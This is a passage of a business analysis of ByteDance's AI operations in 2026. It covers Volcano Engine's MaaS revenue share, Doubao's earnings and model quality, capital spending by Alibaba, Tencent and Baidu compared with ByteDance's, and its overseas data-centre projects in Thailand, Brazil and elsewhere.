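In October 2026, Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud both announced that IDC had ranked them first in China's MaaS market. Both were right. Volcano Engine had 45.1% of all MaaS revenue in the first half of the year, while Alibaba had 46.6% of the part that came from language models. IDC did not publish each company's revenue by type of model, but 钛媒体 estimated it from the market shares (in billions of yuan):

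| January to June 2026 | Language models | Video and other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine | 0.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Alibaba | 2.3 | 0.35 | 2.7 |
| Whole market | 5.0 | 5.6 | 10.6 |

Volcano Engine earned nearly 90% of its model revenue from video, images and other non-language products. Its share of the language-model market was 10.2%, slightly below that of Zhipu, a start-up.

ByteDance's earlier claim to lead the market used a different measure, its share of tokens. Volcano Engine had 49.5% in 2025, a figure that 证券时报 and many others quoted, and Alibaba had 28%. Token share was a reasonable guide when most tokens cost about the same. But 钛媒体 estimates that video tokens cost more than ten times as much as the rest in 2026. They made up only 3% or 4% of the market's volume but nearly a third of its revenue.

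Volcano Engine doesn't appear to be selling MaaS below cost. Its gross margin on the service, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was reportedly above 55% in the first half of 2026. In 2024 it was one of the first Chinese companies to cut its prices drastically. Tan told 36氪 that models at the time could do little except chat and weren't worth higher prices. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs more than those early models but is still nearly 80% cheaper to use than Anthropic's leading models.

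By July, ByteDance's model business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $4 billion a year, according to *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026). That is about 2.3 billion yuan a month, almost three times Volcano Engine's average in IDC's figures for the first half. The two figures may cover different products, but if sales stayed at July's rate, ByteDance would comfortably pass its old target of 15 billion yuan for the year. The $4 billion is still less than 6% of the $70 billion it was considering spending.

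Alibaba is much bigger than Volcano Engine in cloud computing as a whole. Its cloud and computing division had revenue of 48.4 billion yuan in the three months to June 2026, ten times what Volcano Engine earned from MaaS in six months. AI products alone brought Alibaba 12.4 billion yuan in that quarter, but that figure includes rented computing power, which MaaS revenue does not, so the two aren't directly comparable. ByteDance publishes no accounts for Volcano Engine, but these figures don't suggest that it is close to Alibaba. Other providers are growing too. Baidu's revenue from renting out AI chips rose by 184% in the first quarter, according to 钛媒体's *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？*.

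Volcano Engine has a broad customer base to grow from. More than 1.1 million companies and individual developers use it, according to *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026), and the number of companies that use over a trillion tokens a year doubled to more than 200 in the first half of 2026. Carmakers have put Doubao's models into over 7 million vehicles, including Teslas sold in China. But the market for AI in cars is still tiny. According to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026), it was worth 710 million yuan in the first half, and Volcano Engine led it with a 45% share, which works out at about 320 million yuan.

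At the end of July, ByteDance reorganised Doubao, Volcano Engine and its office software, Lark, so they could sell to businesses together. In September, chief executive Liang Rubo promised to put more resources into business customers, Yicai Global reported in *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*.

### What Doubao earns

The Doubao app earned less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet LatePost, as relayed by 凤凰网科技. Most of that was commission on purchases made through the app. Doubao had more than 200 million daily users, so it earned less than half a Chinese cent per user per day. At that rate, it would earn at most $54 million a year, or about 0.03% of ByteDance's 2025 revenue.

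Doubao's popularity adds to ByteDance's computing costs straight away, while the income depends on a business the company is only starting to build. A social network, by contrast, can afford to earn little from each user for years, because showing one more person a video costs almost nothing. Zhu expected rising costs to push Chinese AI apps towards charging users. In July, Moonshot AI limited some of Kimi's consumer services because it was short of computing power and wanted to serve paying users first.

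ByteDance has been careful about charging ordinary users. In June it announced a paid professional version of Doubao, but promised to keep everyday questions, image generation and voice free, according to ITBear. Because rivals also offer free chatbots, ByteDance could quickly lose the lead it spent three years building if it charged everyone. Advertising would avoid that problem, and ByteDance knows the business well, but LatePost's report suggests ads were not yet an important source of income for Doubao.

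Companies are more willing to pay. By mid-November, business customers had signed up to pay more than 2 billion yuan a year for Doubao Work, over five times what the main app would earn in a year at its first-half rate. Doubao Work was less than three months old, so there is little evidence yet of how many customers will renew.

ByteDance may not need Doubao to make much money directly. The app could protect ByteDance's advertising business by keeping people from turning to a rival's chatbot for search and shopping, and that protection would be worth far more than the commissions. The benefit would be very hard to measure, and no published figure shows how much advertising ByteDance has kept because of Doubao.

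### The quality of the models

In late 2025 ByteDance's language models were popular, but Gordon wrote that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or start-ups such as Moonshot AI were generally considered China's best. Grace Shao, an analyst Gordon interviewed, thought ByteDance's strength was in images and video.

Doubao 2.1 Pro, which ByteDance's Seed team released in June 2026, narrowed the gap. It roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model from the US company Anthropic, on Terminal Bench, a test of engineering tasks done by typing commands. It also got the highest score on GDPval, OpenAI's set of work tasks from 44 occupations, and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Pro, a test of long software projects.

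Tan was more restrained than the test results might suggest. In the interview with 36氪, Tan compared the new model with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version of Claude Opus, and said ByteDance had finally become a serious competitor in coding. Tan also thought language models mattered more than video in the long run because they could create more value, but conceded that Seedance was selling better.

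By late July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had matched a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, in some coding tests. Doubao Work now lets its customers choose models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek as well as ByteDance's own. Many software companies offer such a choice, but ByteDance would have less reason to do so if its customers always preferred its own model. Volcano Engine's small share of language-model revenue also suggests that some customers prefer other companies' models, though it is weak evidence about Doubao 2.1 Pro, which came out a week before the end of the period IDC measured.

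ByteDance has a much better claim to lead in video. Seedance 2.0 was among the best in the world in several outside evaluations, according to 王. The short-drama makers' willingness to pay for it is perhaps stronger evidence than any test. In July ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which can make a single shot of up to 30 seconds.

Seedance's main Chinese rival is Kling, from the short-video company Kuaishou. Kling's revenue more than tripled in the second quarter of 2026, to over 850 million yuan, and in July it raised nearly $3 billion. Its newest version produces high-resolution video for film and advertising companies, the customers Seedance needs. A customer who has to generate a scene several times to get one usable clip pays for every attempt, so Kling could win business by being more reliable, even at the same price.

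## What Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have spent since 2025

ByteDance outspent China's other large internet companies in 2025, but Alibaba and Tencent have since caught up with the pace of the smaller of its reported budgets for 2026. Each spent more than 100 billion yuan between April and September, over half of the full-year budget ByteDance was planning in early May. ByteDance is clearly ahead only if it spends close to the $70 billion it was discussing later that month.

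### Results from April to September

All three rivals publish quarterly accounts. The table gives their capital spending in billions of yuan and converts the 2026 totals to dollars at 6.78 yuan, the rate used in the earlier table of ByteDance's budgets. ByteDance publishes no quarterly figures, so its rows show half of each annual figure.

| | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 | Apr–Sep 2026 | In billion dollars |
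|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 38.7 | 31.5 | 67.7 | 50.5 | 118.2 | 17.4 |
| Tencent | 19.1 | 13.0 | 52.8 | 81.4 | 134.2 | 19.8 |
| Baidu | 3.8 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 2.8 |
| ByteDance, on 200 billion yuan a year | | | | | 100 | 14.7 |
| ByteDance, on $70 billion a year | | | | | 237 | 35.0 |

Most of Tencent's figures come from its third-quarter results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公佈* (2026). Alibaba's figures for July to September of 2025 and 2026 are from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). The April-to-June 2025 figures for Alibaba and Tencent are calculated from growth rates of 75% for Alibaba, in TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026), and 176% for Tencent, in InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). Baidu's second-quarter figures are from iTiger's *Baidu's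 AI Segment Generates 12.5 Billion Yuan in Q2 Revenue*. Its latest figure, from 凤凰网's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026), excludes its video-streaming subsidiary iQIYI, which spends very little on equipment.

Together the three companies spent about 271 billion yuan ($40 billion) in those six months of 2026, two and a half times as much as a year earlier. Alibaba's spending rose by nearly 70%, while Tencent's more than quadrupled. Bloomberg put ByteDance's 2025 spending at about 170 billion yuan, an average of 85 billion per half-year. That average was well above the 32 billion Tencent spent from April to September 2025, but closer to Alibaba's 70 billion for the same months.

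### Alibaba

In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That was more than it had spent on them in the previous decade, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

The pledge is no longer much of a guide. It works out at about 32 billion yuan a quarter, and between April and September 2026 Alibaba was spending 59 billion. The four quarters in the table already add up to 188 billion, half of the pledge. At its 2026 pace Alibaba would pass 380 billion by the summer of 2027, even without counting anything it spent between October 2025 and March 2026. (Some of the money goes on offices and other things unrelated to AI, so the real date could be a little later.)

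Alibaba gave several reasons for the increase when it published its September results. It was adding computing power faster to meet customer demand, and chip components had become more expensive. It was also buying more CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server, because it expected customers to use more AI agents. Agents spend part of their time running ordinary software, such as a web browser or a program they have just written, which requires CPUs as well as AI chips. Alibaba also said the timing of its purchases varied, which may be why its spending fell by a quarter between the June and September quarters.

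Revenue at Alibaba's cloud and computing division rose by 53% in the September quarter, to 61 billion yuan. AI products brought in 17.9 billion of that, up from 12.4 billion in the previous quarter. Chief executive Wu Yongming has argued that capital spending must come before growth in this business, and that AI computing equipment should earn back its cost within three years.

It's too early to test that claim because much of the equipment has only just come into use. The division made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. But Alibaba's AI lab and its apps, including the Qwen chatbot, lost 10.5 billion yuan, so the two divisions together lost money. The loss came partly from the higher cost of answering Qwen's users.

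In September 2026 Alibaba set a much bigger target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can supply, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Citigroup analysts estimated that 20 gigawatts could support about $160 billion in annual cloud sales to outside customers by Alibaba's 2033 financial year, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

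A day after announcing the target, Alibaba said it would open its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands within 12 months. A cloud region is a group of data centres that serves customers in one part of the world. Alibaba also planned to expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and France. ByteDance will therefore compete with Alibaba abroad as well as in China, often where Amazon is already established.

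Less than two months later, on 19 November, Wu told investors that changes in computing policy around the world would affect Alibaba's long-term plans for data centres in China and abroad. The US had issued its rule on remote access to AI chips three days earlier. Alibaba might lower both its long-term target for computing power and its total investment, according to its preliminary assessment. Wu also expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in 2027, slower than in the latest quarter.

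A cut might not show in the figures for some time. On the same call, Wu said that Alibaba's investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Wu expected cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, as T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, supplied more processors. Alibaba also kept its goal of more than $100 billion in outside cloud revenue by 2030. That goal will be hard to reach with far fewer data centres, so Alibaba seems more likely to trim or delay the plan than to abandon it.

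### Tencent

Tencent's capital spending fell for most of 2025, from about 27 billion yuan in the first quarter to 19 billion in the second and 13 billion in the third, when it was less than 7% of revenue. It then rose in every reported quarter of 2026, from 32 billion in the first to 53 billion in the second and 81 billion in the third, when it was 39% of revenue. Tencent spent 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 60 billion in the same period of 2025.

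The low spending of 2025 probably reflected some restraint, but US export controls also made advanced chips hard to obtain. Even an ambitious company will report low spending if it can't buy the chips it wants.

Tencent now has products that need the computing power. The most demanding is WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work. Tencent says more than 10 million people use it every day and together consume over 100 trillion tokens, or up to 10 million each. By comparison, ByteDance's models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June across all of its products and customers. Tencent has also set aside more of its chips for outside customers, who pay for access to models or rent the processors directly. Its cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter.

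These products are expensive to run. Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the quarter fell 6% from a year earlier, to 68.1 billion yuan. Without the new AI products, it would have risen 8%, to 83.3 billion.

Costs will rise further because depreciation lags behind spending. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter was more than six times its level a year earlier, while depreciation on its property and equipment rose only 64%, from 7.3 billion to 12 billion yuan.

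Tencent President Martin Lau said on the November call that equipment prices would stay high through 2027 and then fall substantially, Yicai Global reported. He also said that the computing work Tencent gets from the same machines was doubling every year. If he is right, a company that waited until 2028 could buy the same capacity for much less. Tencent is buying now because it wants to launch its AI products before then, and it would presumably lose customers to ByteDance and Alibaba if it waited. ByteDance faces the same choice, with more money at stake.

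### Baidu

Baidu spends much less. Its capital expenditure was 12.1 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) in 2025, up from 8.1 billion in 2024, according to Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). ByteDance spent more than that in an average month. Baidu's spending rose sharply in 2026, to 18.7 billion yuan in the second and third quarters combined, but that was only about a seventh of Tencent's.

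Baidu is also a smaller company. Excluding iQIYI, its third-quarter capital spending was 29% of revenue, compared with 19% at Alibaba. Revenue from advertising, Baidu's main business, fell by 22% from a year earlier, to 11.9 billion yuan, while revenue from cloud infrastructure almost doubled, to 8.2 billion. Showing an advertisement costs Baidu little, but it has to buy chips before it can rent them out, so the shift to cloud computing will keep its spending high even if its total revenue doesn't grow.

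Baidu's managers are more cautious than Alibaba's about buying ahead of demand. According to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*, they told analysts in November that cloud growth was coming mainly from computing power Baidu already had and from keeping its machines busier. They planned to speed up investment in 2027, but only as fast as customer demand and the payback time allowed. To shorten the payback time, they wanted more customers to pay in advance and sign long contracts. They also said Baidu would not blindly chase foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build AI products.

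This policy should leave Baidu with fewer idle servers if demand disappoints. But customers also judge a cloud provider by its models, and 凤凰网 cites a Reuters report that some investors think Baidu's have fallen behind those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Baidu designs some of its own AI chips through a subsidiary, Kunlunxin, which it proposed in January 2026 to spin off and list separately. These chips give Baidu a supply that doesn't depend on Nvidia, and they may also make its spending look smaller. A group's accounts leave out the profit on equipment that one part sells to another, so a Kunlunxin chip in a Baidu data centre should add only its production cost to capital spending, while a similar chip from an outside supplier would add its full price. The same applies to Alibaba's T-Head chips. Neither company's results show how large the effect is.

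### Why the figures are hard to compare

Alibaba's financial year starts in April, so its second quarter of fiscal 2027 ran from July to September 2026. Its fiscal 2026 began three months after Tencent's 2025, a gap that matters when spending grows this fast. The table above avoids this problem by comparing the same calendar months, but other problems remain.

Companies can record spending when equipment arrives or when they pay for it. Tencent recorded 81.4 billion yuan of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 but paid out 65.1 billion. The difference of about 16 billion may reflect equipment it has not yet paid for and equipment it paid for earlier.

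With prepayments, by contrast, cash leaves the company before it receives anything. By InternetUA's figures, Tencent's free cash flow in the second quarter would have been about 51 billion yuan higher without its prepayments for computing power. That is nearly as much as the capital spending it recorded for the quarter, though the two sums may partly overlap. ByteDance's $70 billion could refer to either recorded capital spending or cash paid, and the sources quoted in the press haven't specified which. If ByteDance paid suppliers in late 2026 for servers due in 2027, the choice of measure could change its 2026 total by tens of billions of yuan.

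All these figures also combine spending in China and abroad. ByteDance planned to spend about half of its 2025 budget outside China. Alibaba and Tencent have foreign data centres too, so a company's total doesn't show how much it is investing to win the Chinese market.

Leasing is the biggest obstacle to comparing the companies' capital spending. Suppose three hypothetical companies each need servers worth 30 billion yuan and a building that costs 10 billion. One buys both and reports 40 billion of capital spending. Another buys the servers but rents the building and reports 30 billion. The third rents both and reports none. All three have the same computing power, but the two that rent will have higher running costs over the following years.

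The value of the assets Baidu leases rose from about 9 billion yuan at the start of 2026 to 25.3 billion at the end of September, according to 凤凰网. The increase is almost as large as Baidu's capital spending in the second and third quarters combined. Baidu didn't say what it had leased, but data centres or computing equipment are an obvious guess, given how fast its cloud sales are growing.

### ByteDance's rented data centres

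ByteDance rents on a much larger scale. SemiAnalysis examined about a thousand data centres and 60 operators in China and estimated the country's total capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, ServerNews reported in October 2026. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, ByteDance uses about a fifth of that, or nearly 5 gigawatts, which is more than Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei uses. Most of ByteDance's capacity is in buildings that other companies own. Huawei mostly uses its own data centres, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu own some and rent others.

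ByteDance doesn't publish data about its sites, so the estimate can't be exact. It also covers every kind of computing, including the large capacity ByteDance needs to store and deliver Douyin's videos, so the company's share of China's AI computing can't be assumed to be a fifth just because its share of data-centre space is.

China has another 20 gigawatts of capacity under construction, and companies have announced projects for a further 30. In September, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was negotiating with data-centre operators for 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. The deal would more than double the capacity ByteDance uses in China. It would then have about half of the 20 gigawatts that Alibaba wants worldwide by 2032, though Alibaba's target is already in doubt.

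Because ByteDance rents most of its buildings, it can spend more of its capital budget on chips and servers. Each yuan of that budget should buy more computing power than it would at a company that also pays for land, buildings and electrical transformers. But ByteDance is building its own data centre near Datong, in the northern province of Shanxi, and owning more sites would raise its capital spending without adding chips.

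### Rhodium's total for listed companies

Rhodium Group's forecast, published in September 2026, covers a wider group of companies. Rhodium expected 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, 103% more than in 2025, which implies about 460 billion yuan in 2025. According to Stan, Rhodium expected the total to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It also found that revenue from the companies' AI labs would cover less than 8% of their spending in 2026.

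Stan doesn't name the 13 companies, but the survey covers listed companies, so it presumably leaves out ByteDance, which is not listed. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are among the 13 and kept up their pace from April to September, they would account for about 540 billion yuan, well over half of the total.

Adding ByteDance would raise the total to about 1.13 trillion yuan on its smaller budget, with ByteDance accounting for 18%, or to about 1.41 trillion on its larger one, with ByteDance accounting for 34%. Rhodium's figures cover only AI infrastructure, while ByteDance's may include other investments, so its true share could be somewhat lower.

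### The size of ByteDance's lead

Tencent spent 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Its total for the year would pass 200 billion if it spent more than 34 billion in the last quarter, as it did in both the second and third quarters. If it matched its third quarter, the total would be about 248 billion. Alibaba would spend about 236 billion in a full year at its April-to-September pace, though its 2026 total may be lower if it began the year more slowly.

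If ByteDance spent 200 billion yuan, its capital spending would be about a fifth below Tencent's and probably below Alibaba's too. It might still add as much computing power as either of them. In the invented example above, the company that rented its building spent 30 billion yuan on servers, while the owner spent 40 billion on the same servers and a building. At that ratio, ByteDance's 200 billion would buy as many servers as 267 billion spent by a company that owned all its buildings. The real advantage must be smaller, since Alibaba and Tencent also rent some of their space.

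If ByteDance spent $70 billion, or 475 billion yuan, that would be 1.9 times as much as Tencent spent and twice as much as Alibaba. It would also be about nine-tenths of what Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent together.

ByteDance could probably outspend all three rivals with about 250 billion yuan ($37 billion), well below the full $70 billion. The bottom of the range it was discussing in May, 400 billion yuan, would put it 60% ahead of Tencent. ByteDance could also easily afford the smaller budget, which equals about 15% of its 2025 revenue. Each of the three rivals devoted a higher share of revenue to capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. The $70 billion equals 35%, close to Tencent's level.

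Much of the extra money may be spent outside China. If ByteDance again planned to spend half its budget abroad, a total of $70 billion would leave about 237 billion yuan for China, roughly what Tencent and Alibaba each seem likely to spend worldwide. ByteDance would still outspend both in China, since they also spend some of their money abroad, but by much less than the totals suggest.

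## Competing with Amazon and Microsoft abroad in 2026

By late 2026 ByteDance and its partners had plans for about $42 billion of data centres outside China, but most of the capacity seems to be for TikTok. ByteDance was far behind Amazon and Microsoft in selling computing power to foreign businesses, and its overseas chatbot reached far fewer people than ChatGPT. Its strongest AI product abroad was probably Seedance, its video model.

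Bloomberg reported in May that ByteDance aims to challenge the top US companies abroad, a goal that could refer to several businesses. ByteDance could rent out computing power in competition with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. It could sell AI models and software to companies, where its rivals also include OpenAI and Anthropic. Or it could try to win consumers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Selling software takes far less capital than renting out computing power, because a company can start with rented machines.

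### Thailand, Finland and Malaysia

ByteDance's most expensive project abroad is in Thailand. In May 2026 the country's Board of Investment approved a plan by TikTok's Thai subsidiary to spend 842 billion baht, or about $25 billion, according to TechNode's *TikTok wins approval for $25 billion Thailand data center expansion* (2026). CnTechPost's *TikTok wins approval for $26 billion data center expansion in Thailand* (2026) converts the same sum at a different rate. The subsidiary will add servers and storage in Bangkok and two neighbouring provinces. Its plan made up 88% of the value of the six projects the board approved together.

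TikTok already had a smaller Thai project, worth 127 billion baht ($3.8 billion). The board said this data centre would support TikTok's affiliates and start operating in 2026, according to Bangkok Post's *TikTok to invest $3.8bn in Thailand data centre*.

Approval doesn't oblige TikTok to spend the whole $25 billion, and Thai officials have become more cautious about data centres. *Thailand’s Data Centre Rush* (Durongkaveroj and Jatusripitak, 2026) reports that between 2024 and March 2026, developers applied for investment incentives for projects worth nearly 10% of Thailand's GDP. By November, officials were worried about power and water and had asked the developers of 49 projects to consider a voluntary pause, according to EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026). If TikTok's project is one of the 49, the company could take much longer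 to spend the money.

ByteDance is planning another data centre in Finland for $1.2 billion. The Decoder lists it as part of the company's AI expansion, but CnTechPost describes the recent European investments as TikTok's, so the site is probably meant mainly for European users' videos and personal data.

ByteDance's Malaysian data centres are in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Developers turned to Johor after Singapore stopped allowing new data centres in 2019. Malaysia's trade minister said in June 2024 that ByteDance would invest 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) to create a regional AI hub, including 1.5 billion ringgit to expand in Johor. Chindata, a Chinese data-centre operator, has built a very large site there for ByteDance out of nearly 400 factory-made modules, according to 虎嗅.

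### The port of Pecém in Brazil

ByteDance's largest single data centre outside China is under construction at Pecém, a port in north-eastern Brazil. It will cost $10 billion and need about 300 megawatts of power, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Data center da ByteDance no Brasil enfrenta restrição dos EUA* (2026), a Portuguese version of a Bloomberg report. About 200 megawatts will run the computers, and the rest will power cooling and other needs.

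Two other companies are paying for part of the project. Omnia, a Brazilian developer owned by the investment firm Pátria, is providing the land, buildings, electrical substations and cooling. The wind-power company Casa dos Ventos is spending about 4 billion reais on wind farms and has agreed to supply electricity for about 20 years. ByteDance will install the servers and has signed a lease of more than a decade. Omnia's chief executive, Rodrigo Abreu, told Brazilian media that the project could go ahead only because ByteDance had signed in advance.

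As of May, Omnia expected the first part of the site to open in the third quarter of 2027. The November US chip rule has since delayed a $1.2 billion loan to Omnia, but construction has continued.

Early in November ByteDance was also looking for a developer to build a second, larger phase, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). It had held preliminary talks about a separate data centre outside the port for customers in Brazil. EconoTimes' *ByteDance’s $40 Billion Brazil Project Signals Latin America’s Data-Center Appeal* (2026) puts the cost of the Brazilian complex much higher, at $40 billion, without naming a source. That figure might include later phases, but $10 billion is better supported for the part that Omnia is building.

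The table lists the overseas projects, along with a Saudi cloud region that uses another company's data centres.

| Place | Reported cost | Partner | Power | Intended users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, first project | $3.8 billion | | | TikTok's affiliated companies | Opening due in 2026 |
| Thailand, second project | $25 billion | | | TikTok | Approved in May |
| Finland | $1.2 billion | | | Probably TikTok | Planned |
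| Malaysia | $2.1 billion, including other AI investment | Chindata | | Unclear | At least one large site built |
| Pecém, first phase | $10 billion | Omnia | 300 MW | TikTok only | Under construction |
| Pecém, second phase | | | Over 300 MW | Users outside Brazil | Under discussion |
| Brazil, outside the port | | | | Customers in Brazil | Preliminary talks |
| Saudi Arabia | | Mobily | | BytePlus customers | Announced in September |

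### Who will use the capacity

TikTok said in June that the first phase at Pecém would serve only its own app, in markets other than Brazil, the US, Europe and China. The site will not train AI models. It may still contain many AI chips, because TikTok uses AI to choose videos and check them for banned content. But a data centre that works only for TikTok won't bring ByteDance any cloud customers. It helps the company compete with Meta and YouTube for viewers and advertisers, which it was already doing before the AI boom.

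Tax rules partly explain why ByteDance wants separate sites in Brazil. Companies in Pecém's export zone can import equipment without paying tax, but they have to sell most of their output abroad, so a data centre for Brazilian customers has to be elsewhere. ByteDance could apply for tax relief on that site under a law that Brazil passed in September, if it meets conditions such as using clean power and spending on local research.

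The Thai projects are harder to classify. TikTok's subsidiary is responsible for the larger one, and the board's description mentions only servers, storage and data processing. ByteDance could use some of that capacity for BytePlus, its overseas cloud business, or for its chatbot.

At Pecém's cost per megawatt, $25 billion would pay for about 750 megawatts in Thailand. Together the two sites would then have about a fifth as much capacity as ByteDance uses in China, which SemiAnalysis estimates at nearly 5 gigawatts. The real Thai figure could be quite different, since a megawatt of AI servers costs far more than a megawatt of ordinary storage.

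### BytePlus and its prices

BytePlus sells foreign companies much of what Volcano Engine sells in China, including cloud services, language models and Seedance. In September 2026, BytePlus announced its first public cloud region in the Middle East and Africa, which will use the existing Saudi data centres of Mobily, a telecoms company. The deal saves BytePlus the cost of building its own, and a familiar local partner may reassure Saudi customers. But other cloud providers can make similar deals. Ma reports that Tencent Cloud signed a preliminary agreement with another Saudi company the same month. AWS already has data centres in the region.

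Chinese cloud providers used to sell mainly to Chinese businesses operating abroad. They now also compete for local companies, according to Chen Jing, a researcher Ma interviewed. Chen thought customers in Southeast Asia cared most about cost, those in Europe about compliance and national control over AI, and those in the Middle East about large AI projects. BytePlus's best chance is probably in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance is building the most capacity.

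Price should be BytePlus's main advantage if it charges close to Volcano Engine's Chinese rates. In dollars, those are $0.88 per million input tokens and $4.42 per million output tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro, and about $2.10 for a 15-second Seedance 2.0 clip. BytePlus may charge more because it needs data centres outside China and faces less pressure there from Chinese rivals to cut prices.

There is foreign demand for Chinese models. OpenRouter is a US service that lets developers use models from many companies. Chinese models processed nearly 61.2 trillion tokens on it in one week of September, according to data that Ma cites. That is about 8.7 trillion a day, or roughly 5% of what ByteDance's models were processing in June.

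ByteDance may benefit less from this demand than its Chinese rivals. DeepSeek and several others let anyone download their models, so an American company can run them on AWS without sending data to China. ByteDance keeps most of its models closed, so a low price may not win over companies that are cautious about their data.

### Trae and Seedance

Trae is ByteDance's tool for writing software with the help of AI agents. At a conference in Singapore in June 2026, Kan Yang, the head of solutions at BytePlus, named Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as Trae's competitors, according to *ByteDance takes direct aim at Claude Code and Codex at SuperAI Singapore* (Chen, 2026). His statement shows which market BytePlus wants to enter, but it is little evidence of how many customers the company has won there.

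Trae has competed on price since ByteDance introduced a paid version in 2025. The subscription cost $10 a month, half the price of the standard Claude and ChatGPT plans, which included coding tools. But some of Trae's original appeal came from its American models. In September 2025 Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Trae, barred companies under Chinese control from using its models, and Trae stopped offering Claude two months later.

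Doubao 2.1 Pro, which came out shortly after Kan's speech, makes this less of a handicap. A developer can also switch coding tools in an afternoon, so this market is easier to enter than cloud computing, though customers can leave just as easily.

Seedance has a better chance abroad, and ByteDance can offer it through CapCut, its popular video-editing app, but copyright is an obstacle. When Seedance 2.0 appeared in February 2026, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American films and shows without permission on a massive scale. Chinese makers of short dramas bought Seedance anyway, but a foreign film company or advertiser may worry about being sued. Stricter filters would ease that worry but would also block some videos customers want to make.

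### Cloud revenue

ByteDance does not publish revenue for BytePlus, but its whole model business was bringing in $4 billion a year by July 2026, which is a rough upper limit on BytePlus's revenue from models. Much of that $4 billion came from customers in China.

AWS had revenue of $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $4 billion every 11 days. Microsoft reported more than $75 billion of revenue from Azure in the year to June 2025. Both businesses have grown since, so these figures understate the gap. They also cover all kinds of cloud computing, while ByteDance's $4 billion is only for AI models. But BytePlus would need tens of billions of dollars a year from ordinary cloud services to narrow the gap much.

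Even Alibaba's cloud revenue, about $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, was only a little over a quarter of AWS's revenue a year earlier.

BytePlus would need to grow enormously to pay for a large share of the overseas spending. If ByteDance spent half of a $70 billion budget abroad, it would need almost $12 billion a year after running costs to earn back the $35 billion in three years, the payback time Alibaba expects. That is about three times the revenue of ByteDance's entire model business in July. TikTok's advertising and shopping income can cover a good part of this, since TikTok will use many of the machines. ByteDance can therefore afford to build abroad without many cloud customers, though it would then be challenging Meta more than Amazon or Microsoft.

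### Consumers outside China

ByteDance's chatbot for users abroad is Dola, known as Cici until late 2025. ChatGPT and Gemini each have at least a billion users, so Dola would lag far behind them even if it matched Doubao's 419 million.

ByteDance could promote Dola cheaply on TikTok, as it promoted Doubao on Douyin. But Doubao grew in China, where ChatGPT and Gemini aren't officially available and most people were trying a chatbot for the first time. In many other countries, ByteDance would have to persuade people to switch from a chatbot they already use. Google can also put Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine, which gives it even more free promotion than ByteDance gets from TikTok.

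The US is an even harder market because a joint venture now runs TikTok's American app, which may limit how freely ByteDance can promote its other products there.

Dola's best prospects are in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, where many people use TikTok and may not want to pay for a chatbot. These users would bring in less money, though, because advertisers pay less to reach them. At first, a popular Dola, like Doubao, would probably cost ByteDance far more than it earned.

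### The gap in capital spending

In spring 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend around $725 billion that year, according to The Decoder. Il Sole 24 Ore describes this figure as a maximum, so it can reasonably be compared with ByteDance's "as much as" $70 billion, which is also a maximum.

ByteDance's maximum of $70 billion is 9.7% of the four American companies' projected total and 39% of their projected average of $181 billion. Its firmer budget of about $30 billion is only 4% of the total and 17% of the average. The Decoder noted that the American total was still rising. If it has since reached $800 billion, ByteDance's maximum would be 8.8% of it.

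Amazon expected to spend $200 billion in 2026, up from more than $130 billion in 2025, Asia Tech Review reported. That increase was about as large as ByteDance's maximum budget. If ByteDance spent $70 billion, its spending would rise from about 19% of Amazon's to 35%, but the gap would still widen from about $105 billion to $130 billion.

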